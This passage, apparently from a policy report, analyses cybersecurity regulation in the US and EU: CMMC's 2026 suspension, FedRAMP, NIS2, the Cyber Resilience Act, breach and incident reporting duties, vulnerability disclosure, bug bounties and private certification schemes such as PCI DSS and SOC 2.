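On 13 July 2026 the department, now also called the Department of War, suspended Phase II before it began and opened a 60-day review. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the official announcement, attributes the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs" that were driving innovative companies out of defence work. Suppliers still have to protect the information and assess themselves, and the government will inspect a selection of them. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, adds that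 a companion memo required contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from solicitations and existing contracts.

### Was the assessment too expensive?

Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II*, a law firm's briefing, cites the official estimate that an outside assessment would cost each of about 76,000 businesses between $104,670 and $117,768. A certificate lasts three years, so that is about $37,000 a year, the figure Schoemaker also gives. A self-assessment costs about $14,300 a year. For 80,000 companies, outside assessments would cost $1.8 billion a year more than self-assessments.

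Kelly Loeffler, head of the Small Business Administration, gave a far higher figure in a statement quoted by GovConWire, a trade news site. She spoke of compliance costs "approaching as much as $600,000". Most of the difference between that figure and the price of an assessment is presumably the cost of the security measures themselves, meaning software, equipment, staff and documents. Suppliers' contracts have required those measures since 2017. A company that still has to spend half a million dollars on them before an assessment has probably not been meeting its contracts, even if it attested that it was.

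The industry's replies to the review give this reading some support. Hive Systems' blog post *CMMC Pause* describes press reports on internal summaries of 997 replies. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Some also named the assessors' fees. Hive Systems sells CMMC services and so has a commercial interest in the programme's survival, but it is right to distinguish the cost of being secure from the cost of proving it.

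The shortage of assessors was a more serious obstacle. There were only around 100 in May 2026, and *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cited experts who said the programme needed thousands. To assess 76,000 businesses every three years, each of the 100 would have had to complete about five assessments a week. The same bottleneck had slowed the NSA's evaluators in the 1980s, although this time the government had left the work to a private market. Congress was considering a $50 million grant programme to help small suppliers, which would have come to about $660 each if divided among all 76,000 businesses.

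Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, defended the pause in September. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she told a conference, according to *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026). Davies wants continuous checks instead of an inspection at a single moment. She also pointed out that CMMC protects data but does not cover keeping a factory's production line running during an attack. More than half of over 1,100 replies favoured the pause, she said, though these came largely from companies that would have paid for the assessments.

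Her criticism of periodic inspections is fair, but it applies more strongly to self-assessments, which are also periodic and which the department's own auditors had found unreliable. The department itself seems unsure of their value. One of its questions to industry, reproduced by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), was whether self-assessments improve cybersecurity in practice. The 2019 audit had examined only whether suppliers filled them in accurately.

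Outside assessors asked how the government would now know that suppliers were following its policies, and Davies conceded that this was unresolved. The Cyber AB, the body that accredits the assessors, called the programme's market-based approach "the converse of bureaucracy". *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that universities, which take part because they do defence research, wanted more flexible requirements and better access to the department's experts.

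By late October the review had produced short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Hive Systems' summary of them includes clearer marking of sensitive information, credit for work done under other security frameworks and perhaps a narrower restart of Phase II. The department had approved none of them. In December a Florida assessment firm sued the Pentagon, arguing that it had bypassed public rulemaking when it paused its requirement for outside audits (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*, 2026).

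### Cloud services and the queue for approval

Federal agencies may use a cloud service for government data only after it passes through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). Officials place the service in a low, moderate or high category according to the damage a breach could do, with stricter requirements for higher categories. A private assessor examines the service and reports to both the company and the government. The government then decides whether to authorise the service and can later withdraw authorisation.

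Schoemaker considers FedRAMP a more successful use of private auditors than CMMC, for two reasons. It needs far fewer audits, because it examines individual cloud products rather than every supplier's entire network. It also leaves the decision with the government, which answers Kendall's objection.

FedRAMP still could not keep up with applications from providers. Mitch and colleagues, citing a 2024 review by Congress's auditors, report that some agencies responded to the delays by using services that had no authorisation. A quicker, looser process might have checked those services more than the strict one did. In March 2025 the agency that runs FedRAMP announced a redesign, FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the written documentation with automated checks. Automation suits cloud services because their providers change them continually. But software can confirm that a setting is correct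 more easily than it can judge whether a company's staff would notice an intruder.

### The European route: organisations and products

The European Union imposes security duties directly, through one law for organisations and another for products, and relies less on its power as a customer.

The EU's NIS2 Directive, adopted in December 2022, covers 18 sectors, including energy, transport, banking, health, water and digital infrastructure. It generally applies to organisations with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in yearly turnover. They must take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures in ten areas, among them backups, suppliers, staff training, encryption and the handling of vulnerabilities. The directive mixes the two styles of rule, because it fixes the topics but leaves most of the methods open. Senior managers must approve and oversee the measures, and may be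 personally liable if they fail to.

NIS2 also focuses regulators' limited inspection capacity on "essential" organisations, mostly large ones in the most critical sectors. Regulators may inspect these at any time, but they act against "important" organisations only when they have some indication of a violation. The maximum fine is at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for an essential organisation, and at least €7 million or 1.4 percent for an important one.

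A directive takes effect through national laws, and member states had until 17 October 2024 to pass them. That November, the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 states for missing the deadline, and 19 had still not fully complied by May 2025. Companies operating in several countries therefore faced different versions of the duty, or none. In January 2026 the Commission proposed amendments to simplify the directive and clarify its scope.

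The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 is a regulation, so it applies without national laws to implement it. It covers "products with digital elements", which means most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, from routers and operating systems to toys. Manufacturers may not sell a product with known vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit. They must ship it with secure default settings, keep a list of its software components, and fix vulnerabilities free of charge throughout a support period of at least five years, or less if people are likely to use the product for less time.

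Common Criteria certificates covered only the version tested, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to provide updates after a product is sold. The Act also shifts a burden to manufacturers, because when a company abandons a product soon after selling it, its customers and anyone attacked through their devices currently bear the consequences.

Despite the act's many duties, manufacturers of most products assess themselves and sign a declaration. Only certain categories, such as firewalls, always need an outside assessment, while makers of others, such as password managers, can avoid one by following an approved European standard. American experience with self-attestation is a reason for caution, though European authorities will be able to order unsafe products off the market and fine a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover. Under the act as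 adopted, a reporting duty applies from September 2026 and the main duties apply from 11 December 2027, so no one can yet say how well the act works.

### Detailed rules, flexible rules and small firms

People who have to follow security rules disagree about whether detailed ones are better. A security manager who worked under NISP, the very detailed rules for classified information, told Mitch and colleagues that they were easier to understand and comply with because they were unambiguous. Others they interviewed found such rules too rigid for real workplaces, and one expert warned of "check-the-box" compliance.

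The American audits suggest that a lack of basic measures is a more common failing than box-ticking. The defence contractors in 2019 and many of the health organisations lacked measures that any competent list would include. Almost everyone agrees on controls such as multifactor authentication, so a detailed rule for them loses little and is much easier to check than a flexible one. Flexibility is more useful where the right answer varies. A company with 20 employees needs different defences against a dishonest member of staff than one with 20,000. Several regimes already mix the two styles, for example by setting fixed rules for access controls and allowing more freedom on insider threats.

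Outcome-based rules also depend on inspectors' judgement, and two competent inspectors may disagree about the same plan. This approach suited a limited number of high-risk chemical sites, each with an inspector who knew the site, but it would be hard to extend to a million health organisations.

Small firms can suffer under either style of rule. A fixed cost takes up a larger share of their revenue. For example, $37,000 a year is almost 2 percent of revenue for a supplier with sales of $2 million, and about 0.002 percent for one with sales of $2 billion. Many businesses with fewer than 50 employees say that the rules for defence contractors keep them out of government work. Flexible rules can spare small firms from paying for unsuitable measures, but require expertise they don't have. Small health care providers had trouble completing the risk assessments that HIPAA requires, even though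 the government offers templates and interactive tools. Free training and advice help with the lack of expertise. Tiered requirements help with the cost, provided officials can identify the small firms that hold the information attackers most want.

Mitch and colleagues had too little public data to rank the regimes by how well they keep attackers out. They also warn that some features of the regimes reflect political bargains rather than deliberate design. Their most reliable findings are therefore about compliance. Firms comply less when no independent party checks on them, and checks fail when the regulator lacks the staff or legal power to carry them out.

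### Advice for governments that buy AI

Schoemaker, an Air Force major, used the contractors' history to advise American agencies on buying AI. The US government awards more than $760 billion in contracts a year, and suppliers often use the practices they adopt for government work in their commercial business too. NIST's cybersecurity framework spread around the world partly for this reason. Members of Congress and industry leaders have proposed using contracts in the same way to enforce AI standards.

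His first recommendation is to sort AI systems into several levels of risk before writing requirements, as NIST did for government computer systems after a 2002 law. White House guidance from March 2024 had only two categories, systems that affect safety and systems that affect people's rights. It therefore imposed the same minimum practices on an AI-controlled sorting arm in a factory and an AI-controlled seeker in a missile. President Trump revoked the executive order behind that guidance in January 2025, but any later scheme still has to distinguish between levels of risk.

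Audits would then depend on the risk level, so the government would pay for inspections only where a failure would be serious. Private auditors could do much of the work under the supervision of a government centre of expertise, with officials making the final decision. Contracts should also require suppliers to report AI incidents and should allow agencies to share those reports.

Schoemaker's least obvious recommendation concerns the buyers. Suppliers had to protect sensitive defence information from 2017, but the department did not issue instructions and compulsory training for its own staff until 2020. Auditors found that officials had sent out documents without the markings that told contractors what to protect, and in 2023 they found that staff still did not consistently complete the training. Industry made the same complaint about markings in its replies to the 2026 review. Suppliers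 can hardly comply with a rule if the customer hasn't told them which files it covers. Similarly, officials who buy AI systems will need to know at least which of their uses count as high-risk.

It is uncertain how much pressure government contracts can put on a frontier developer. In 2022, federal awards for AI totaled $3.3 billion, less than half a percent of all federal contract spending. Mitch and colleagues note that firms that do not depend on government contracts can decline the work if the conditions are too burdensome, whereas a nuclear operator has no such choice.

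Schoemaker expects outside audits of AI to go more smoothly than CMMC because an AI system, like a cloud service, is usually a single product that an auditor can examine on its own. That is plausible when an agency wants to know whether a system is fit for a particular use, but less so when the audit is meant to check protection against the theft of model weights. The auditor would then have to examine the developer's networks, buildings and staff, much as a CMMC assessor examines a whole company. However, there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a hundred assessors would be more than enough.

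## 2003 to 2026: Compulsory disclosure of breaches, and the reporting of vulnerabilities

American officials had 60 investigators for a million health organisations, so they mostly inspected those that had already reported a breach. Disclosure laws make this reliance on self-reporting a deliberate policy. They require organisations to disclose their own security failures to someone who can act on the information, rather than having the government check everyone.

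What a notice should contain depends on who receives it. Customers need to know which data the thief took so that they can respond, for example by cancelling a card whose number has leaked. Investors want to know what the incident will cost the company. A government agency needs to know quickly how the attacker got in so that it can warn other likely targets, which it can often do without naming the victim.

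### California's law and its spread

In April 2002 an intruder got into a California state computer centre that held payroll records on about 265,000 state employees, who heard about it only weeks later. That year the legislature passed the first American breach notification law, which took effect on 1 July 2003. It requires organisations to tell Californians when an unauthorised person has acquired certain unencrypted data about them, such as a name together with a Social Security number. The law originally required notice without unreasonable delay, and since January 2026 organisations have generally had 30 days to give it.

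The law encourages encryption without requiring it. A company that loses an encrypted laptop does not have to notify anyone, so encryption, which is cheap, can save it the expense and embarrassment of sending notices.

California's law also led to disclosure in other states. In 2005, ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal records, disclosed that criminals posing as legitimate businesses had bought records from it. It first notified about 35,000 Californians, the only people it had a legal duty to tell. After officials elsewhere protested, it notified some 110,000 people in the rest of the country. Other states soon passed their own laws. More than 40 states had one by the end of 2008, and Alabama became the fiftieth in 2018.

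Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, argues that these laws reduce the externality by making companies bear more of the cost of a breach. A company that sends a notice pays for postage and may lose customers or face lawsuits, although nobody sets the total amount. Critics cited in iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* complained that the laws imposed unnecessary costs, made companies reluctant to use customer data for new services, and forced them to follow dozens of versions of essentially the same law.

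### Did the laws reduce identity theft?

Because states adopted disclosure laws in different years, researchers could compare them. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2002 to 2009, and found that the laws reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1 percent. Suppose complaints rise from 100 to 110 per 100,000 people in a state that adopts a law, and from 100 to 117 in a similar state that has none. National trends should affect both states, so the method attributes the difference of about 6 percent to the law.

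The estimate was not very stable. In an earlier workshop version with data up to 2007, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2008) estimated a reduction of about 2 percent, which was not statistically significant. The published result used two more years of data, during which more states had laws.

Disclosure laws were never likely to reduce identity theft by much, because at most 35 percent of known identity thefts came from corporate data breaches. Even if the laws had prevented half of those, the total would have fallen by at most 17.5 percent.

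Complaints are also an imperfect measure of theft. Someone who receives a notice may check their bank statements, discover a fraud they would have missed and complain to the FTC, so complaints could rise even if thefts fell. A national retailer that improves its security because of California's law also protects people in states without one, which reduces the difference between states with and without laws. Both problems would make the laws look less effective than they were. States also chose when to act, and those that acted early may have been dealing with identity theft in other ways as well, which could bias the comparison in either direction.

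Aniket Kesari, a legal scholar, later examined which provisions mattered, in work described in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*. Kesari compared each state that adopted a law with a weighted mix of other states with a similar earlier record of complaints. Notices to consumers had little effect on their own. Laws that also required companies to notify state regulators were associated with a fall of about 10 percent in reported identity theft, while laws with no exemption for low-risk breaches were associated with a rise of about 4 percent. The rise may have occurred because people who get too many letters start to ignore them, or it may reflect more complaints rather than more thefts.

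This evidence does not show whether firms spent more on security, because identity theft could also fall if customers protected themselves. Few companies publish their security budgets, so researchers have looked for indirect signs. Raviv Murciano-Goroff (2019) used the age of the software on companies' web servers, since old versions often contain known vulnerabilities, and found that the laws led firms to run only slightly newer software. Musaib Ashraf and Jayanthi Sunder (2023) found that investors demanded a somewhat lower return from firms after their states adopted such laws, as one would expect if managers had reduced the risk of a breach. These signs are imperfect, since a firm can update its web server and neglect the database behind it, but both suggest a small improvement in security.

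### Reports to governments

Notifying customers of a breach does little to help the attacker's next target. The US government long relied on victims to volunteer information that could help other companies. Congress moved to mandatory reporting in 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links to two attacks. In one, intruders hid malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds. In the other, ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel pipeline.

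Once the rules take effect, critical infrastructure organisations will have to report a serious incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. They will have 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, explained in November 2026 that such reports are needed because what one organisation detects helps protect another.

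CISA has had trouble finishing the rules. Its April 2024 draft would have covered an estimated 316,000 organisations, many of which asked for a narrower scope. The agency missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and set a new target of May 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025, *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026*), which it also missed. In June 2026 it held another round of public meetings on the draft (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). The final rule went to the White House on 1 October and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). More than four years after Congress passed the law, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

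Some evidence suggests that warnings can arrive in time. In 2023 CISA sent more than 1,200 alerts to organisations that ransomware gangs appeared to have broken into but whose files they had not yet encrypted. The alerts relied on voluntary tips from researchers and companies, so they are better evidence for the value of warnings than for compulsory reporting. They also don't show how many attacks the recipients then stopped.

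American banks already have 36 hours to tell their regulators about a serious breach, according to Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*. The regulators have promised to tell banks within 72 hours about breaches of the regulators' own systems, but only in an unenforceable memo. Banks have reason to want a stronger commitment, because reports about weaknesses are themselves worth stealing. Defence contractors already have to report within 72 hours, and Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*, reports that a similar rule for other federal contractors is nearly complete.

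In Europe, NIS2 requires the organisations it covers to report significant incidents to a national authority or incident response team. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to report severe incidents affecting their products' security and any vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the online platform through which manufacturers file, and its *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the steps.

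### Reports to investors

In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident in a public filing within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would want to know about it. The filing must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. A company may not unreasonably delay deciding whether an incident is material, but the Attorney General can delay publication if it would endanger national security or public safety.

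The main duties now compare as follows:

| Duty | Who hears | What starts the clock | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California breach law | Affected residents | Discovery of the breach | 30 days | In force |
| SEC rule | Investors and the public | The company's decision that the incident is material | 4 business days | In force; the SEC is reviewing its disclosure rules |
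| US bank rule | Bank regulators | The bank's decision that the incident is serious enough | 36 hours | In force |
| CIRCIA | CISA | Reasonable belief in an incident; payment of a ransom | 72 hours; 24 hours | Final rule at the White House on 10 November |
| NIS2 | National authority or response team | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, a month more for a final report | In force through national laws |
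| Cyber Resilience Act | National response teams and ENISA | Awareness of an exploited vulnerability or severe incident | 24 and 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available, or a month after the fuller notice for an incident | In force since 11 September |

Companies file under the SEC rule less often than the argument over it might suggest. In the two years after the SEC clarified the rule's scope in 2024, 29 companies filed under it, according to a law firm's count cited in American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*. Another 50 disclosed incidents through a voluntary part of the same form, which the SEC had told companies to use when they had not judged an incident material. Nearly two thirds of the companies therefore disclosed an incident without conceding that it was important enough to require disclosure. Some of them were no doubt right, but each company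 makes that judgement itself, and outsiders can rarely check it.

### The case against SolarWinds

The SEC's best-known attempt to punish a company for its statements about security relied on older law. In October 2023 the commission sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for fraud. The company's website carried a "Security Statement" describing good practices, while internal documents described serious weaknesses. In one, an engineer warned that the remote-access set-up was "not very secure".

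In July 2024 the court threw out most of the case. It let the claim about the Security Statement go ahead because the SEC had plausibly alleged that the statement was misleading about passwords and access controls. According to Mondaq's *SEC dismisses cyber disclosure case against SolarWinds and CISO*, the judge regarded SolarWinds' other statements from before the attack as too vague to be fraudulent, and found that its first filings about the attack had not misled investors. The judge also rejected the SEC's attempt to treat cybersecurity measures as part of the "internal accounting controls" that securities law requires. Accepting this argument would have let the SEC punish a company for weak security even if the company had said nothing false about it.

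The SEC dropped its remaining claims on 20 November 2025 and cannot bring them again, so no court decided whether the Security Statement was fraudulent. In its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC described the decision as discretionary and not necessarily a reflection of its position on other cases. The 2024 ruling still gives companies a fairly clear rule of thumb. A specific, false claim about passwords can lead to a fraud case, but a vague claim to take security seriously probably won't. A cautious company may respond by improving its passwords or by publishing less about them.

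### What companies object to

The most common complaint about incident reporting rules is that they require duplicate reports. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal incident reporting requirements in force, run by 22 agencies. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a consultancy's account of recent meetings on the subject, describes how a utility may have to report one incident to several agencies with different definitions and deadlines.

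A listed bank that discovers a ransomware attack at nine on a Monday morning, and recognises at once that it is serious, must tell its regulator by nine on Tuesday evening. If CIRCIA's rules were in force and covered the bank, it would also have to report the attack to CISA by nine on Thursday morning. If it paid a ransom at noon on Wednesday, it would have to report the payment to CISA by noon on Thursday. If the bank decides on Thursday that the incident is material, it has until the following Wednesday to tell investors. It must tell its Californian customers within 30 days. Most of the staff who can answer the questions in these reports are also trying to get the bank running again.

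CIRCIA partly addresses duplicate reporting by exempting an organisation from reporting to CISA if it has already given another agency substantially similar information within a similar timeframe, provided that agency and CISA have an agreement to share it. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the final rule would fit existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Nobody can check this until the rule is published.

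The EU has the same problem and has proposed a single entry point for reports under several laws. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that national governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. They still need a deal with the European Parliament, where disagreement inside the largest party group had interrupted talks, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a report from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. A single form would remove much of the duplicated typing, but it would not settle which incidents must be reported or who should receive the reports.

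A more serious objection, mainly to public notices, is that they can disclose incidents too early. Five American banking associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to rescind its incident rule. They accept confidential reports to regulators but argue that public filings show attackers which companies are vulnerable. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank, is quoted in American Banker as calling it "a stretch" to describe such filings as a roadmap for attackers, because they need not reveal the vulnerability or the attacker's route.

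Anjelica Dortch, who represents community banks, replies that even a filing without detail could prompt AI systems to scan the company automatically. American Banker counters with two assessments, from 2024 and January 2025, which found that AI mostly sped up familiar attacks. Those are now too old to settle the matter, since AI agents were carrying out multi-stage data thefts by 2026. Still, there are only a few dozen filings a year, and an automated attacker can scan every listed bank without waiting for a filing.

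The banks have a stronger point about ransom negotiations. A filing confirms to the attackers that the damage is material, and Erez Liebermann, a lawyer who advises companies on these disclosures, says that attackers have cited the SEC's requirements while bargaining. In November 2023 one gang reported its victim, the software company MeridianLink, to the SEC for failing to disclose the attack, although the rule had not yet taken effect. A longer deadline during negotiations would be a narrower fix than repealing the rule. After repeal, regulators would still be told about attacks but investors would not, and Dalton argues that markets could then no longer judge how well a company manages the risk.

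Companies also fear that whatever they write down will be used against them. SolarWinds' internal documents became the core of the SEC's complaint. In 2020 a court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it an outside firm's report on its breach. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people in the field for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often take charge of a breach investigation to keep its findings confidential in court. The lawyers may then tell investigators to write no report or to leave out recommendations, so the company's own engineers may never learn what went wrong.

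Congress anticipated part of this problem. Under CIRCIA, litigants cannot use a report to CISA as evidence, and regulators cannot base an enforcement action on information they obtained only through it. These protections do not cover the company's other records of the incident, so lawyers still have a reason to limit those. A confidential report that nobody can use in court helps CISA warn others, but it puts little financial pressure on the company that failed.

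### How people report vulnerabilities

Breach notices come after an attack, but researchers often find a vulnerability before anyone has used it and have to decide whom to tell. If they publish at once, attackers can use the flaw before a fix exists. If they tell only the vendor, it may do nothing. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the compromise that researchers and software companies worked out over several decades, largely without legislation.

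Log4j, a free component that records events inside a great many Java programs, provides a well-known example. In November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, found that an attacker could type a certain line of text into something as ordinary as a login box and make the server run the attacker's code. The case went through the usual steps, though not smoothly:

1. The finder reports privately. Chen wrote to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j, on 24 November.
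2. The vendor reproduces the flaw and works out which versions contain it.
3. Finder and vendor settle on a deadline for publication. Google's Project Zero, a team of vulnerability researchers, normally allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw.
4. An authorised organisation assigns an identifier, in this case CVE-2021-44228.
5. The vendor releases a patch. Details of the Log4j flaw leaked on 9 December, and Apache released its fix around the same time. The fix proved incomplete, so a related flaw got its own number and more patches followed.
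6. The vendor and finder publish the details, so that users know which versions to replace. Project Zero usually waits another 30 days after a timely patch, to give people time to install it.

The deadline gives the finder leverage over a slow vendor, and there is good evidence that it works. Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) found that publishing a flaw's details increased the chance of the vendor releasing a patch at any given moment by almost two and a half times. But a patch protects only people who install it, and attackers can use the published details to find the flaw on machines whose owners haven't.

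### The CVE catalogue

The identifier comes from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that MITRE launched in 1999. Before then, security companies used different names for the same flaw, so a customer with two scanning tools could not tell whether the tools had found one problem or two. A CVE number contains a year and a serial number, but does not show how dangerous the flaw is. Several hundred organisations, many of them software companies, can assign numbers for their own products.

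When a vulnerability has a shared name, a regulator can give a precise order to fix it. Since 2021 CISA has kept a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, and federal agencies must fix each one by a set date. An inspector can use a scanner to check whether they have.

The CVE catalogue has depended on a single American contract. In April 2025 MITRE warned that funding for the catalogue was about to run out, and CISA extended the contract at the last moment. The EU opened its own vulnerability database the following month. A second database makes the system less dependent on the US government, but two sets of names for vulnerabilities could bring back the confusion that CVE removed.

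The Cyber Resilience Act has now added a legal duty to report exploited vulnerabilities to these voluntary arrangements (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026, *Get Ready*). The definition requires "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability without the system owner's permission (quoted in Brombach, 2026, *CRA Reporting*). A flaw that a researcher reports privately, and that nobody has exploited, does not trigger the duty.

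Many security experts opposed the reporting duty while the EU was drafting it. In an open letter in October 2023, they warned that governments would hold a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies could steal or the governments' own intelligence services could use. China had given them a reason to worry by requiring manufacturers to report vulnerabilities to a ministry within 48 hours, whether or not attackers have exploited them. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for failing to tell it promptly about the Log4j vulnerability.

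The final act partly addresses the letter's concerns. The first response team to receive a report may delay passing it to other countries when it has good security reasons, and in exceptional cases a manufacturer can initially limit the information ENISA receives. The case for secrecy is also weaker because attackers already know about any flaw that the act covers, although the flaw becomes more dangerous if more attackers learn of it.

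The platform opened on 11 September 2026, the day the duty began. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reports that manufacturers have to type each notification into a web form because the first version cannot receive reports directly from their software. The platform will not accept voluntary reports, including those of near misses, until a later version.

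### Bounties and legal protection

Some organisations run bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws. In 2016 the US Defense Department invited outsiders to test several of its public websites. About 1,400 people registered and found 138 valid vulnerabilities. The programme cost about $150,000, or roughly $1,100 per flaw, far less than the department expected to pay a contractor for similar work.

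Bug bounties pay for results, so the buyer doesn't have to judge a tester's skill in advance, but it does have to judge every report. The volunteers behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026 after receiving large numbers of worthless reports, many of them written with AI. Bounties also direct attention to flaws that one person can find and prove alone. A company gains little from learning about more flaws if it has no staff to fix them.

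Researchers need legal protection as well as money, because testing someone else's system can look the same as breaking into it. In 2008 Boston's transit authority obtained a court order that stopped three students from giving a talk on weaknesses in its fare cards. A judge lifted the order ten days later, after the conference had ended. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main computer crime law. Companies can still sue, so many publish policies stating what researchers may test and promising not to take legal action against those who comply. Such a promise covers only the company's own systems, and researchers who go beyond the stated limits may lose its protection.

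### Flaws without a name or a fix

Coordinated disclosure works best when a flaw has clear boundaries. Two people who find the same flaw must be able to agree that it is the same, or a catalogue number cannot identify it. Somebody must be able to list the affected versions and change the code. A test should then show that the attack no longer works, and users need a way to install the new version. The Log4j flaw met all these conditions and still caused months of work, partly because many organisations did not know which of their programs contained Log4j.

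Spectre, a weakness that researchers made public in January 2018, was hard to fix because it came from the design of modern processors. These processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next, and the guesses leave traces from which an attacker can work out secret data. Manufacturers had about six months' notice but could not replace the processors already in use. They released changes that made particular attacks harder, though some of these changes also slowed computers down. Researchers kept finding variants for years, and each got its own number in the CVE catalogue, but no single patch could remove the design that the variants had in common.

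Many people have proposed copying these arrangements for AI. NTIA's *Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms* (2024), part of a report by a US government agency, endorses bounties for AI vulnerabilities and suggests considering a naming scheme modelled on CVE. How well that works will depend on how many weaknesses in AI models can be patched, like the one in Log4j, and how many can only be mitigated, like Spectre, because they stem from the underlying design.

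## 2004 to 2026: Private certificates, auditors and insurers

Breach notices and patches come after somebody has found a weakness. Companies want evidence that a supplier is secure before they give it their data, and since the mid-2000s they have usually relied on private assessors for this evidence.

Suppose a software company runs payroll for 200 customers. The customers' contracts require the company to produce a report from an outside assessor, because 200 separate inspections a year would be expensive and most customers wouldn't know what to look for. The company picks the assessor, agrees with it on which systems to examine, pays the bill and sends the same report to every customer. Card networks make a similar demand of shops, and insurers make one of the firms they cover.

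One examination can serve many readers, which keeps the cost down. The readers want it to be strict, but the supplier chooses and pays the assessor, and wants a clean report before the contract starts. Laboratories under the Common Criteria had the same conflict of interest.

### What the main schemes examine

The card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, merged their separate security rules into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) at the end of 2004. It has 12 main requirements for protecting card data. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) describes how the checks depend on a shop's size. A shop with more than six million card transactions a year needs an on-site audit. One with fewer than a million fills in a questionnaire and hires a company to scan its website for weaknesses every quarter. The shop sends the results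 to its bank, which can close its card account if the results are bad.

American cloud and software companies are usually asked for a SOC 2 report. A certified public accountant examines the controls that a company uses to protect customers' data and gives an opinion on them, which is not strictly a certification. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year. Every report covers security, and the company can add other subjects such as privacy or availability.

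ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing security. A company lists its risks, decides how to handle each one and records which of the standard's suggested controls it uses. An auditor then checks that managers run this process. Two certified companies can therefore have quite different defences.

Cyber Essentials, which the British government launched in 2014, is much narrower. It covers five technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt updates. These are meant to stop common attacks that need little skill.

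| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Who assesses | How long the result holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | Protection of card data | Approved auditors for the largest shops; a questionnaire and outside scans for most others | A quarter for a scan, a year for an audit |
| SOC 2 | Controls that the company has described | Certified public accountants | No expiry date, but customers usually want a new report every year |
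| ISO 27001 | The company's process for managing risks | Certification bodies | Three years, with yearly checks |
| Cyber Essentials | Five technical controls | A certification body reviews a self-assessment; the "Plus" level adds tests | One year |

When an assessor makes a mistake, other people usually bear most of the loss. If thieves steal card numbers from a shop, the banks that issued the cards refund the fraud and replace the cards. Card network rules then let the banks recover some of the money from the shop. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 have no such arrangement, so customers have to seek compensation under their contracts or in court. Those customers may also have to answer to their own customers and regulators. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that legal liability for a flawed certificate may fall on the companies that relied on it.

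### An experiment on the card industry's scanners

Rahaman and colleagues tested the card industry's scanning companies by building an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws. A remote scanner could in principle detect 29 of them, and the industry's rules require a shop to fix 26 of those before it can pass. It could not detect the other six, such as storing administrators' passwords in plain text, so for those the scheme relies on the shop's answers to the questionnaire.

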